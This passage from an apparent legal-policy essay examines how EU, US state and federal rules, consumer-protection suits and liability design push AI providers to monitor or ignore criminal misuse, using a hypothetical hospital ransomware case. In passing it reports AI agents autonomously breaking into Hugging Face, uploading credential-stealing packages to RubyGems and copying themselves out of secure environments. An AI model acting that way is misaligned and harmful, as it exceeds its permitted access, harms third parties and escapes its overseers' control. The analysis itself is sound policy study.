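The second duty covers use as well as development, so a provider can't ignore what its customers do. The 2025 Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, names "cyber offence" as one of four risks that every signatory must address. This includes the danger that a model makes large attacks more damaging or easier for criminals to carry out. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against that limit, and keep watching for problems after release. The Code's suggested safeguards include filtering requests and answers, and giving access to vetted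 users first, much as a trusted-access program does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

These duties concern risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A provider can meet them and still fail to detect one gang, so an attack on a single hospital does not prove that the provider breached its duties.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The hospital would receive none of that money, because the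 Act gives victims no claim for damages.

#### Whether providers must report attacks by users

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) examines the reporting duty. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, is a think tank. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers four results:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
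- breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI says "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would leave out most hacking. The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Although that phrase seems to cover only attacks on the provider, LawAI argues that it also covers attacks by a model, because the guidelines mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment.

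LawAI is concerned with models that attack on their own, such as OpenAI's in the Hugging Face break-in, but its reasoning partly applies to misuse. The Code requires a report if a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious breach, whoever directed the model. Signatories must first report such a breach within five days, or within two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A ransomware attack that injured a patient would fall under the Act's own definition. If the attack only locked files that the hospital later restored, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible, that no physical property was harmed, and that the breach did not involve the provider's own infrastructure.

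Providers may well prefer the narrower reading. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but did not report one in May 2026, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Some of them tried to steal users' credentials. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and LawAI suggests also shielding companies from sanctions when they report. These measures can help only if the provider knows that its model was involved.

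### State laws written for runaway models

In the United States, the strongest rules now in force come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

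SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack (or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it) with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evade the control of its developer or user.

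The second clause does not cover ordinary hacking by a person, however much damage it causes. People directed both the August 2025 extortion campaign and that autumn's espionage campaign, so the clause would not have covered either, even if losses had passed $1 billion.

The other two clauses don't cover attacks directed by a user either. Malicious software is not one of the listed weapons, and extortion and theft appear only in the clause that requires a lack of human oversight. California's attorney general could argue that a model evades its developer's control when a user tricks it into ignoring its safeguards. But the clause on evading control describes something the model does, and a model that follows a criminal's instructions is still under its user's control.

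California may have an indirect route, because it can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. If the developer promises in its framework to monitor for hacking by users, the attorney general could try to enforce that promise. The developer would reply that the statute covers only promises about catastrophic risk. It could also remove the promise from the next version, though it would have to publish its reasons.

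Even when a model carries out an attack, the reporting rules usually don't apply. LawAI points out that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer may not have to report an agent that escapes and hacks another company. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend amendments. LawAI wants developers to report every autonomous cyberattack and any damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure requirement would matter more to a hospital because it would apply whether or not a human was overseeing the model.

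New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 use largely the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), so they probably have the same gap. They are stricter than California's law in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty is $3 million for each repeated violation, compared with $1 million in California. SB 315 also requires yearly audits.

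*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to designate organizations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405 gives it until January 2029 to create a register of AI auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

Federal oversight still relies mainly on the executive branch. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for developers to share some models with the government before release. The White House has not published the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain them, according to LaCasse.

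As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to put such oversight into law but had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how far they cover misuse.

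The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, comes closest to explicitly covering cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help. It copies much of California's definition, including the clause on cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But it adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons that a model must not help someone develop or release, and that clause has no condition about oversight. If a gang used a model to write ransomware that cost a payment company $2 billion, the ransomware might count as a cyber weapon even though people ran the attack. The bill also covers intangible property, so the company could count its lost data as damage.

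The provider could reply that the bill does not define a cyber weapon and that it covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". The bill might not cover a model that combines well-known techniques much faster than a person can, even though that speed is a large part of what attackers gain from it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The July bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

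Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing rule, a regulator can deal with misuse before any user has access, for example by refusing approval until the provider verifies people who ask for help with high-risk security work. Whether the MONITOR Act would lead to such conditions depends on what the regulator has to consider.

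The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards, which could cover misuse.

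Its liability provision is probably narrower. Hashim and colleagues say it would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". The break-in at Hugging Face clearly fits. An attack ordered by a gang fits only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer, because the gang intended the attack. The final text should settle this, because the wider reading would create something close to strict liability for misuse.

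Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The senators who called for liability at a panel on September 30 argued that holding companies responsible for misuse would give them more reason to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents, Law360 reported. That argument conflates misuse by people with attacks by rogue agents, which the bills treat differently. A law that punishes developers for rogue agents may do nothing about criminals who direct AI to carry out attacks.

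### Suits under existing law

Public authorities can already sue under consumer protection law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. It asks the court to stop deceptive and unfair practices and to end what it calls a public nuisance. The ten counts also include negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal. Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation in April over the Florida State University shooting.

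The complaint opens with shootings, suicides and harm to children, but its deception theory would also apply to hacking. A provider that tells the public its model refuses to help with break-ins could face the same claim if it knew that the refusals often failed. Public nuisance is a less reliable basis for a claim. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend it to a drug company's marketing of opioids. One reason was that the company did not control how people used the drugs after sale, though the provider of a hosted model has more control over how people use it.

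California's November suit and most official inquiries into hacking concern the Hugging Face break-in. LaCasse reported that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in. No attorney general appears to have sued a provider because a user hacked someone.

*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is a useful precedent for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Neovi ran a website that let users create and send checks, but it did little to confirm that they had authority over the bank accounts they named. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. Neovi blamed the fraudsters, but a federal appeals court held that creating and delivering unverified checks was itself an unfair practice, and that the FTC did not have to prove that Neovi knew of the harm. The victims were not Neovi's customers, just as a hospital attacked with an AI model is not the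 customer of the model's provider.

The FTC has been more cautious about AI tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving users the means to post fake reviews. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering its review-writing feature, but in December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, canceled the order and concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation. The FTC is therefore unlikely, for now, to sue a provider merely because criminals could misuse its model. A provider that ignored thousands of false claims of authorization would more closely resemble Neovi.

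### How a public rule affects a private suit

A victim who sues a provider can sometimes rely on the provider's breach of a public rule. In many American states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse automatically counts as negligence, a doctrine called negligence per se. Other states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligent in itself.

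The rule applies only if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the plaintiff. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English shipowner carried the plaintiff's sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. The pens would have saved them, but the plaintiff lost because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep on board.

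A hospital that relied on SB 53 would have the same problem. Even if it had broken its published framework, the provider would argue that the statute is meant to prevent catastrophes and autonomous attacks, not a $20 million ransomware attack run by people. The hospital could still present the broken promise as evidence of what the provider considered reasonable.

In Europe, the patient could use a breach of mandatory safety rules to have a court presume a defect under the EU product directive. The hospital's claim would depend on national law. In Germany, it could recover purely financial loss if a court read Article 55 as a law meant to protect victims like the hospital, but the provider would argue that the article protects the public in general. No court appears to have decided this question.

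Complying with a rule usually helps the provider's defense but does not end the case. American juries can treat compliance as evidence of care and still decide that a careful company would have done more. Congress can change this by overriding state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred state-law claims about its safety, because Congress had expressly overridden state requirements for medical devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a suit over a drug with a federally approved label, since Congress had not done the same for drugs.

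If Congress adopted a licensing system like MONITOR's, providers would try to use their licenses as a defense against suits for damages, as Medtronic did with its approval. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, which makes that defense harder. An earlier Senate draft would have overridden them (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal law should therefore state expressly whether approval bars suits for damages.

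Regulators can also obtain evidence that a victim could never get alone, but it helps victims only if regulators share it. California publishes only a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives. LawAI proposes letting the state compel testimony and publish its findings, and requiring developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. The preserved evidence would help a hospital that learned which model its attackers used only a year after the attack.

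### Slow rules, weak expertise and capture

Legislation is slow compared with AI development. The EU started enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models more than two years after adopting the Act. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, though the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Thresholds based on computing power can also go out of date. LawAI expects developers to surpass today's best models using fewer than 10^26 operations, and notes that the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in may have been below SB 53's threshold.

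Legislators can partly solve this by letting an agency update the rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require an annual review of the minimum standards, but it would let the regulator raise the computing threshold and not lower it. The regulator will need to lower it if training becomes more efficient. LawAI would instead make developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, regardless of size.

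Courts are not necessarily faster, because they have to wait for a suitable case. In a separate statement to Congress, LawAI defended liability but warned that courts may be slow to respond to AI because they can rule only on the facts before them.

Shavell's point about knowledge is a stronger objection, because AI companies understand their models better than any agency does and can pay specialists far more. To address this, the SAFE bill would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would instead use independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess developers. Under the July version of FRONTIER, such a body would need a federal license, would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe.

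That last rule gives the assessor a reason to be thorough, but also a reason to avoid difficult cases. If developers choose and pay their own assessors, as companies do with financial auditors, the assessors may also feel pressure to approve their clients' work. Arthur Andersen depended on Enron for tens of millions of dollars a year and approved Enron's misleading accounts. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning assessors itself and charging developers a fee.

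Government evaluators would at first know less about each company than private assessors would, but they would have less reason to please it. They could also learn from intelligence agencies which cyberattacks were under way, something private assessors could not easily do.

Companies can also influence the rules, a problem known as regulatory capture. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI has lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, which could help the public and also suit a company that can afford a large compliance staff.

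Regulatory capture is a reason to keep private suits available, since a jury does not need the industry's cooperation. But it does not justify relying on suits alone, because companies can also lobby against liability, and SB 3444 would have given them immunity from it. A federal law that sets minimum duties and leaves state rules and damages claims in place would make it harder for companies to escape responsibility by winning over one agency or legislature.

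### The hospital case under public rules

If the hospital were in Munich and the provider had signed the Code of Practice, the Commission could investigate in all three versions. In version A, it would ask whether the provider had tested the model's hacking abilities and monitored its use as promised. Failing to detect one gang would not be enough for a fine. In version B, one reviewer's bad decision probably would not be enough either, unless it resulted from a wider failure, such as giving reviewers only a few seconds per flag. Version C would be the clearest breach if the provider had told the AI Office that it verified security testers but had simply taken them at their word.

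The patient's serious injury should trigger a report to the AI Office once the provider learns that its model contributed. The provider would probably learn this sooner in version B, where the account was already flagged.

California could do much less. SB 53's definition would not cover any version, because people directed the attack and the harm was far below the thresholds. The state could best argue that the provider broke its own framework, for instance if it had promised to suspend accounts used to plan attacks but left the gang's account open in version B. The maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million, which is 5 percent of the hospital's loss. That might not deter a provider that saved $5 million a year by cutting its review team.

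The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the same $1 billion threshold, so even if it refers to ransomware as a cyber weapon, that would not help an individual hospital. MONITOR or SAFE could help earlier if the regulator blocked the model's release until the provider checked claims of authorization. SAFE's liability provision would apply only on the broader reading of "unintended".

The FTC or a state attorney general would have the best case in version C, because the provider, like Neovi, acted on a claim of authority that it did not check. Evidence of many similar lies, not just the gang's, would strengthen the case. In version B, a prosecutor could allege deception if the provider had advertised that its staff stopped attacks. In version A, the case would be weak unless the provider had exaggerated what its monitoring could detect.

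Most of these authorities would seek fines or changes to the provider's practices, so the hospital and the patient would usually have to sue for their own losses. An investigation could still help them. If the FTC found that the provider had skipped thousands of checks, the hospital's lawyers could cite that finding to show how cheaply the provider could have exposed the gang's lie.

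## Whether liability makes providers look for misuse or look away

The hospital's lawyers could cite the number of skipped checks only if the provider had counted them. The threat of a lawsuit could therefore lead a provider either to watch its users more closely or to learn as little about them as possible.

Supporters of liability expect it to make companies look harder for misuse. Axios reported in August 2026 that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to identify risks and test for them before release. Ramakrishnan defends negligence suits but fears that they also discourage companies from investigating. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends largely on what the law makes a provider pay for.

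If a provider owes damages only for misuse it knew about, the more misuse it discovers, the more it might owe. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warned that under rules that depend on a company's state of mind, model makers might try to escape liability by not finding out what their models say or why. The 1995 ruling against Prodigy, which lost because it moderated its message boards, created the same problem for online services. If a provider owes damages for all misuse, ignorance is no defense and catching attackers early saves money. But the provider still has a reason not to monitor, because monitoring creates much of the evidence victims need.

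### A hundred misusing accounts

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose 100 accounts on a hosted model would each cause $1 million of harm. Monitoring costs the provider $5 million a year and flags 80 of them. Reviewers close 70 and wrongly leave 10 open, so the harm falls from $100 million to $30 million. For another $2 million, the provider could train its reviewers well enough to close all 80. The table gives the provider's total cost, in millions of dollars, under five rules:

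| Rule | No monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring with better review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Liability for actual knowledge | 0 | 15 | 7 |
| Strict liability | 100 | 35 | 27 |
| Negligence that requires monitoring and careful review | 100 | 15 | 7 |
| Safe harbor for providers that monitor | 100 | 5 | 7 |

Without liability, providers have no legal reason to pay for monitoring. Those that host their models still monitor for misuse, to protect their reputations and because many of their staff want to prevent attacks.

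The actual-knowledge rule gives providers less reason to monitor than no liability would. A provider that doesn't monitor owes nothing, because it doesn't know which accounts are being misused. If it monitors, it pays $5 million for the system and, assuming a court treats a reviewed flag as knowledge, $10 million for the accounts its reviewers saw and left open. Better review reduces the bill to $7 million, but the provider would still pay less by not monitoring.

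Under strict liability, the provider pays for whatever harm remains, so monitoring saves it $65 million and better review saves another $8 million. It also has a reason to look for the 20 accounts its software missed. If a better detector cost $8 million and caught 15 of them, the provider would buy it.

Under negligence, the provider owes nothing for those 20 accounts as long as a careful company would have missed them too. It would buy the better detector only if a court might find it careless for not doing so. It pays for the 10 accounts that its reviewers wrongly left open, so it has a reason to train its reviewers. The $100 million in the first column assumes that a court makes a provider without monitoring pay for everything. If the provider could prove that 20 accounts would have escaped any reasonable system, it would owe $80 million, and monitoring would still be much cheaper.

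The safe harbor also leads to monitoring, because a provider that doesn't monitor loses its immunity and, in this example, owes for all the harm. But once the provider has a system running, it owes nothing for its reviewers' mistakes, so it has no financial reason to spend the $2 million on training them. It could even replace them with cheaper reviewers who leave most flagged accounts open. A legislature can avoid this by making careful review a condition of the immunity, but courts would then have to decide what counts as careful, as they do in negligence cases.

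*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents an economic model of AI systems that make things up. In the model, holding the businesses that operate these systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor. The invented example suggests that the same condition applies to misuse, and that a rule can lead providers to monitor and still leave their reviewers careless.

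### When monitoring helps the plaintiffs

The table assumes that every victim can prove which model the attackers used. Without the provider's records, many can't.

Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits give a company another reason not to investigate its product's dangers. It already has commercial reasons, since bad news drives customers away. Test results and incident reports can also help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, and proof of knowledge can bring punitive damages. Makers of cars, chemicals and toys face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test and report. AI developers have faced much less of this pressure, and the public depends on them for most of what it knows about the risks of their newest models.

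According to Ramakrishnan, strict liability would be at best a partial solution, because juries would still award more when they saw evidence of bad behavior. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more costly to the company, since a victim has to prove little else.

Suppose, in the invented example, that only a quarter of victims could identify the model without monitoring records, while those records would let every remaining victim prove a claim. Under strict liability, a provider would owe $25 million if it didn't monitor and bear $35 million in costs if it did, so it would save $10 million by not monitoring. Under negligence, monitoring would cost $15 million and remain the cheaper choice. Strict liability stops encouraging monitoring once fewer than 35 percent of victims could prove their claims without it, and negligence does so below 15 percent. The real share of victims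 who could prove their claims may be higher than a quarter, because hosted providers already keep some records for billing and security, but nobody has measured it.

#### Lawyers who ask for no report

The best evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages record-keeping comes from companies that hackers have broken into. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with such break-ins. None of the 23 lawyers among them always wanted investigators to write a final report on what had gone wrong, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

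Many of the lawyers blamed two court decisions, from 2020 and 2021, that had forced companies to give such reports to plaintiffs. One lawyer said that about three quarters of investigations had produced a written report before the first decision, and that at least three quarters now did not. Lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing, because a company that adopted only three of nine suggestions might later have to explain why it hadn't adopted the other six. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that, as a result, their clients struggled to learn from attacks and technical staff had no document to show executives when asking for money.

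The percentages come from interviews, mostly with people whose firms handle many breaches, so they don't describe every company. The lawyers also advised victims of attacks, not suppliers of tools. But the finding matters for both sides of the hospital case. The provider's lawyers might discourage a written review of how the gang escaped notice. The hospital's lawyers might tell its investigators not to write a report, even though a report could be the hospital's best chance of learning which model the gang used.

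#### Diligence as a defense

A provider that looks for problems can also use its records to defend itself, which a provider that never looked could not do. In 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI responded that it had thoroughly tested the model before and after release, and pointed to its published safety results.

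*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation should reduce a careful developer's liability, and contrasts such documentation with the "strategic overlooking" that preceded the Fukushima nuclear accident. The plant's operator calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could reach the site, but had not strengthened the plant by the time one struck in 2011. The calculation later became central evidence in cases against the operator's executives.

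Fukushima offers evidence both for looking for risks and for looking away. The operator would have been much better off if it had acted on the tsunami estimate, but its executives would have been easier to defend if nobody had made one. A company deciding whether to investigate doesn't yet know whether the findings will help or hurt it. Several of the breach lawyers were more willing to request a report when the client's security had been good, which suggests how companies may handle this uncertainty. If AI providers do the same, the records the public sees will come mostly from careful companies.

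### Reports of child abuse material

American law on child sexual abuse material has relied on an actual-knowledge rule for years. An online company that knows of such material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Under the U.S. Code, a company with at least 100 million monthly users can owe up to $850,000 for a first knowing and willful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones. The limits were $150,000 and $300,000 in the U.S. Code (2022). The law expressly does not require companies to monitor users or search for anything.

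Many companies search anyway. They sent 21.2 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, which suggests that a knowledge rule doesn't always make companies look away. But the effort is very uneven. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 sent a report in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total. In 2023 Apple sent 267 reports while Meta sent about 30 million. Part of that gap exists because Meta runs huge social networks, while Apple mostly sells devices and private storage. But Apple had also dropped a plan to check photos that users uploaded, after objections about privacy, as the law allowed.

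A duty to report what a company already knows can still produce a lot of information. U.S. Congress' *REPORT Act* (2024) strengthened the reporting rules and extended them to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Platforms made 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*. Trafficking reports from all sources rose 323 percent between 2024 and 2025, which NCMEC attributes to the new duty.

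This evidence is only partly encouraging for AI. A company that finds abuse material usually has to do little more than send a report, and federal law limits suits against it over the reporting. An AI provider that discovers a hacker may face a $20 million claim, so it has much more reason to avoid finding out.

The reports also vary in quality. In 2025, more than 10 percent of company reports lacked enough information to show where the offense had happened. NCMEC listed 12 companies where more than half of the reports had this problem, including xAI, Amazon AI Services and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Amazon's AI business sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected material in AI training data, none with information that could lead police to an offender or a victim. NCMEC says that Amazon's and xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

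Companies also leave out details that only they can easily supply. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted files had labeled just over 11,000 as AI-generated, although the reporting form had included that option since October 2023.

Poor reports waste their readers' time. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* found that the CyberTipline is enormously valuable and leads to rescues and prosecutions, but that police struggle to tell which reports are urgent. The researchers wrote in Lawfare that they interviewed 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. Officers believed they spent time on reports they should have set aside and overlooked others that could have revealed ongoing abuse. The fines punish a company for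 failing to report, so they do little to improve the quality of its reports.

### Suspicious transactions at banks

Congress chose a stricter approach for banks, which must look for money laundering. The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to run a monitoring program and generally to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury within 30 days of detecting them. The law protects the bank from being sued by the customer over the report and forbids it to tell the customer about it. For failing to monitor adequately, TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department said 92 percent of the bank's transaction volume had gone unmonitored for more than six years.

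Banks responded to these incentives by reporting a great deal. They and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4 percent of the reports. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can also search the government's database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72 percent of investigators at six federal agencies had used bank reports in their work.

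The economist Előd Takáts explained the flood of reports in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf". A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a customer who turns out to be a criminal, but loses almost nothing by reporting an honest one. If fines rise far enough, it reports nearly everyone who looks odd, and investigators can no longer tell which customers the bank really suspects. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and even charging banks a fee for each report.

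An AI provider could flood the police with reports in the same way. Suppose the 100 misusing accounts are among 10 million, and the software that catches 80 of them also flags 0.1 percent of the others, or about 10,000 honest customers. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the law required a report for every flag, the police would receive about 126 reports for each attacker caught. If it required a report only when a trained reviewer found good evidence of an attack, they would receive far fewer, but would miss any attacker the reviewer wrongly cleared.

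### What AI providers disclose about their monitoring

AI providers publish some figures about misuse, but few that would let an outsider judge how well they detect hacking. Anthropic reports on its transparency page that it banned more than a million accounts in the second half of 2025. It also reports the number of appeals and reversed bans, which gives a rough idea of how often it bans honest users, but it does not say how many of the bans were for hacking. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that total covers scams and political influence campaigns as well as hacking.

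Providers disclose detection times less often. Anthropic said how long it investigated the 2025 espionage campaign, but not how long that summer's extortionist had gone unnoticed. Providers say even less about referrals to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it may refer a user to law enforcement if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A plan to lock a hospital's computers might meet that standard, but a plan to steal from a payment company would not. The Tumbler Ridge suits depend partly on OpenAI's decision to ban an account without telling the police.

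The exception is child safety, where the law requires reports. OpenAI sent the CyberTipline 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Growth in abuse is unlikely to explain all of this 79-fold increase, because OpenAI also had more users, had added ways to upload images, and had invested in reviewing reports. The count depends on the company's products and effort as well as its users' crimes. A count of banned hackers would have the same weakness, since it could fall by half either because the provider had deterred attackers or because it had cut its review team.

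An outsider would need to know how many attackers the system missed, how often reviewers wrongly cleared a flag, and how long attackers were active before anyone noticed. Nobody can calculate these from the figures providers publish, and a provider may not know them itself, because an attacker it never detects doesn't appear in its records. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management is still voluntary, so providers mostly decide for themselves what to measure and publish.

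### The cost to privacy

All of these rules protect victims by having companies watch their users. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes requiring developers to investigate the harm that chatbots can do to their own users. It concedes that an obligation to know "is also a form of power over the user", because developers have to monitor people more closely to meet it. Closer monitoring is harder to justify for hacking, because the people it protects are mostly not the users being monitored.

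In the example with 10 million accounts, software scans everyone's requests, and reviewers may read the conversations of 10,000 honest customers to find 80 attackers. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and businesses paste in unreleased code. Monitoring harms many users slightly, so it rarely leads to a lawsuit. A provider that weighs only its expected damages will therefore monitor too much under a strict rule, just as it monitors too little under an actual-knowledge rule.

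Storing conversations also creates risks, because thieves can steal them and courts can demand them for reasons unrelated to misuse. In May 2025, a judge hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A law that requires providers to keep logs should limit how long they keep them and what anyone else may use them for.

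The Fourth Amendment may also limit how far American legislatures can go in requiring providers to search for misuse. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules as searches subject to the amendment. A defendant could make a similar argument about chats that the government had required a provider to search, and ask a court to exclude them as evidence. This is one reason the child-abuse law leaves searching to companies. Bank monitoring avoids the problem because the Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional privacy interest in their banks' records. Courts would probably give conversations with a chatbot more protection, as some have done for email. A rule that only makes careless providers pay damages is less open to this objection than a direct order to search, though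 very high damages might leave providers little choice but to search.

Some monitoring is less intrusive. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses a model to summarize conversations and group them by topic, so that staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. This can reveal a campaign spread over many accounts, but someone still has to go back to the individual records to close any of those accounts.

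### Making it safer to look

Four remedies could keep a provider from profiting by its own ignorance, and they work best in combination.

A constructive knowledge rule would change the numbers most directly, because it would treat the provider as knowing whatever reasonable monitoring would have revealed. In the invented example, a provider that didn't monitor would owe $80 million instead of nothing, so monitoring for $15 million would be much cheaper. The rule would work almost like negligence and share its vagueness, since a court would have to decide after an attack what a reasonable system would have caught.

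*Operational Agency* (2026) would base that decision partly on an AI system's own logs and risk assessments. It argues that a developer who has these records has a duty to act on them, and compares them to the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about two tugs caught in a storm. On its own, this duty would give providers another reason to look away, because they could avoid it by keeping no logs. But the tugs' owner was held liable because the tugs had no working radios, so the case better supports requiring providers to keep logs.

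A second remedy is to protect providers that check for misuse in good faith. If nothing a provider found through voluntary monitoring counted as knowledge, the cost of monitoring under the actual-knowledge rule would fall from $15 million to $5 million, but doing nothing would still be cheaper. The protection would also cover the reviewer in version B who read a ransom note addressed to the hospital and ignored it. Legislators could limit the protection to honest misjudgments, such as mistaking a criminal's network scan for routine testing. Even then, it would not give providers a reason to monitor, so it needs to accompany a duty.

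Confidential reporting addresses the fear that plaintiffs will use a company's candid account of a failure against it. Courts cannot make banks hand over their suspicious activity reports, although the underlying transaction records remain available as evidence. Similarly, under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, plaintiffs can't use a company's report to the government, but they can still obtain documents the company created for other purposes. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar rule for investigations of break-ins. It would keep the investigators' work confidential, whether or not a lawyer had hired them, but require the company to disclose specific evidence and analysis.

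For an AI provider, that could mean a confidential report explaining why its reviewer had left an account open, while the account's logs and the reviewer's original notes stayed available to the hospital. Otherwise, the provider could keep the most damaging evidence from the hospital by putting it in the confidential report. Insurers need this information too. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, say that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident data for fear that plaintiffs will obtain it. They conclude that regulators will have to require reports, audits and tests.

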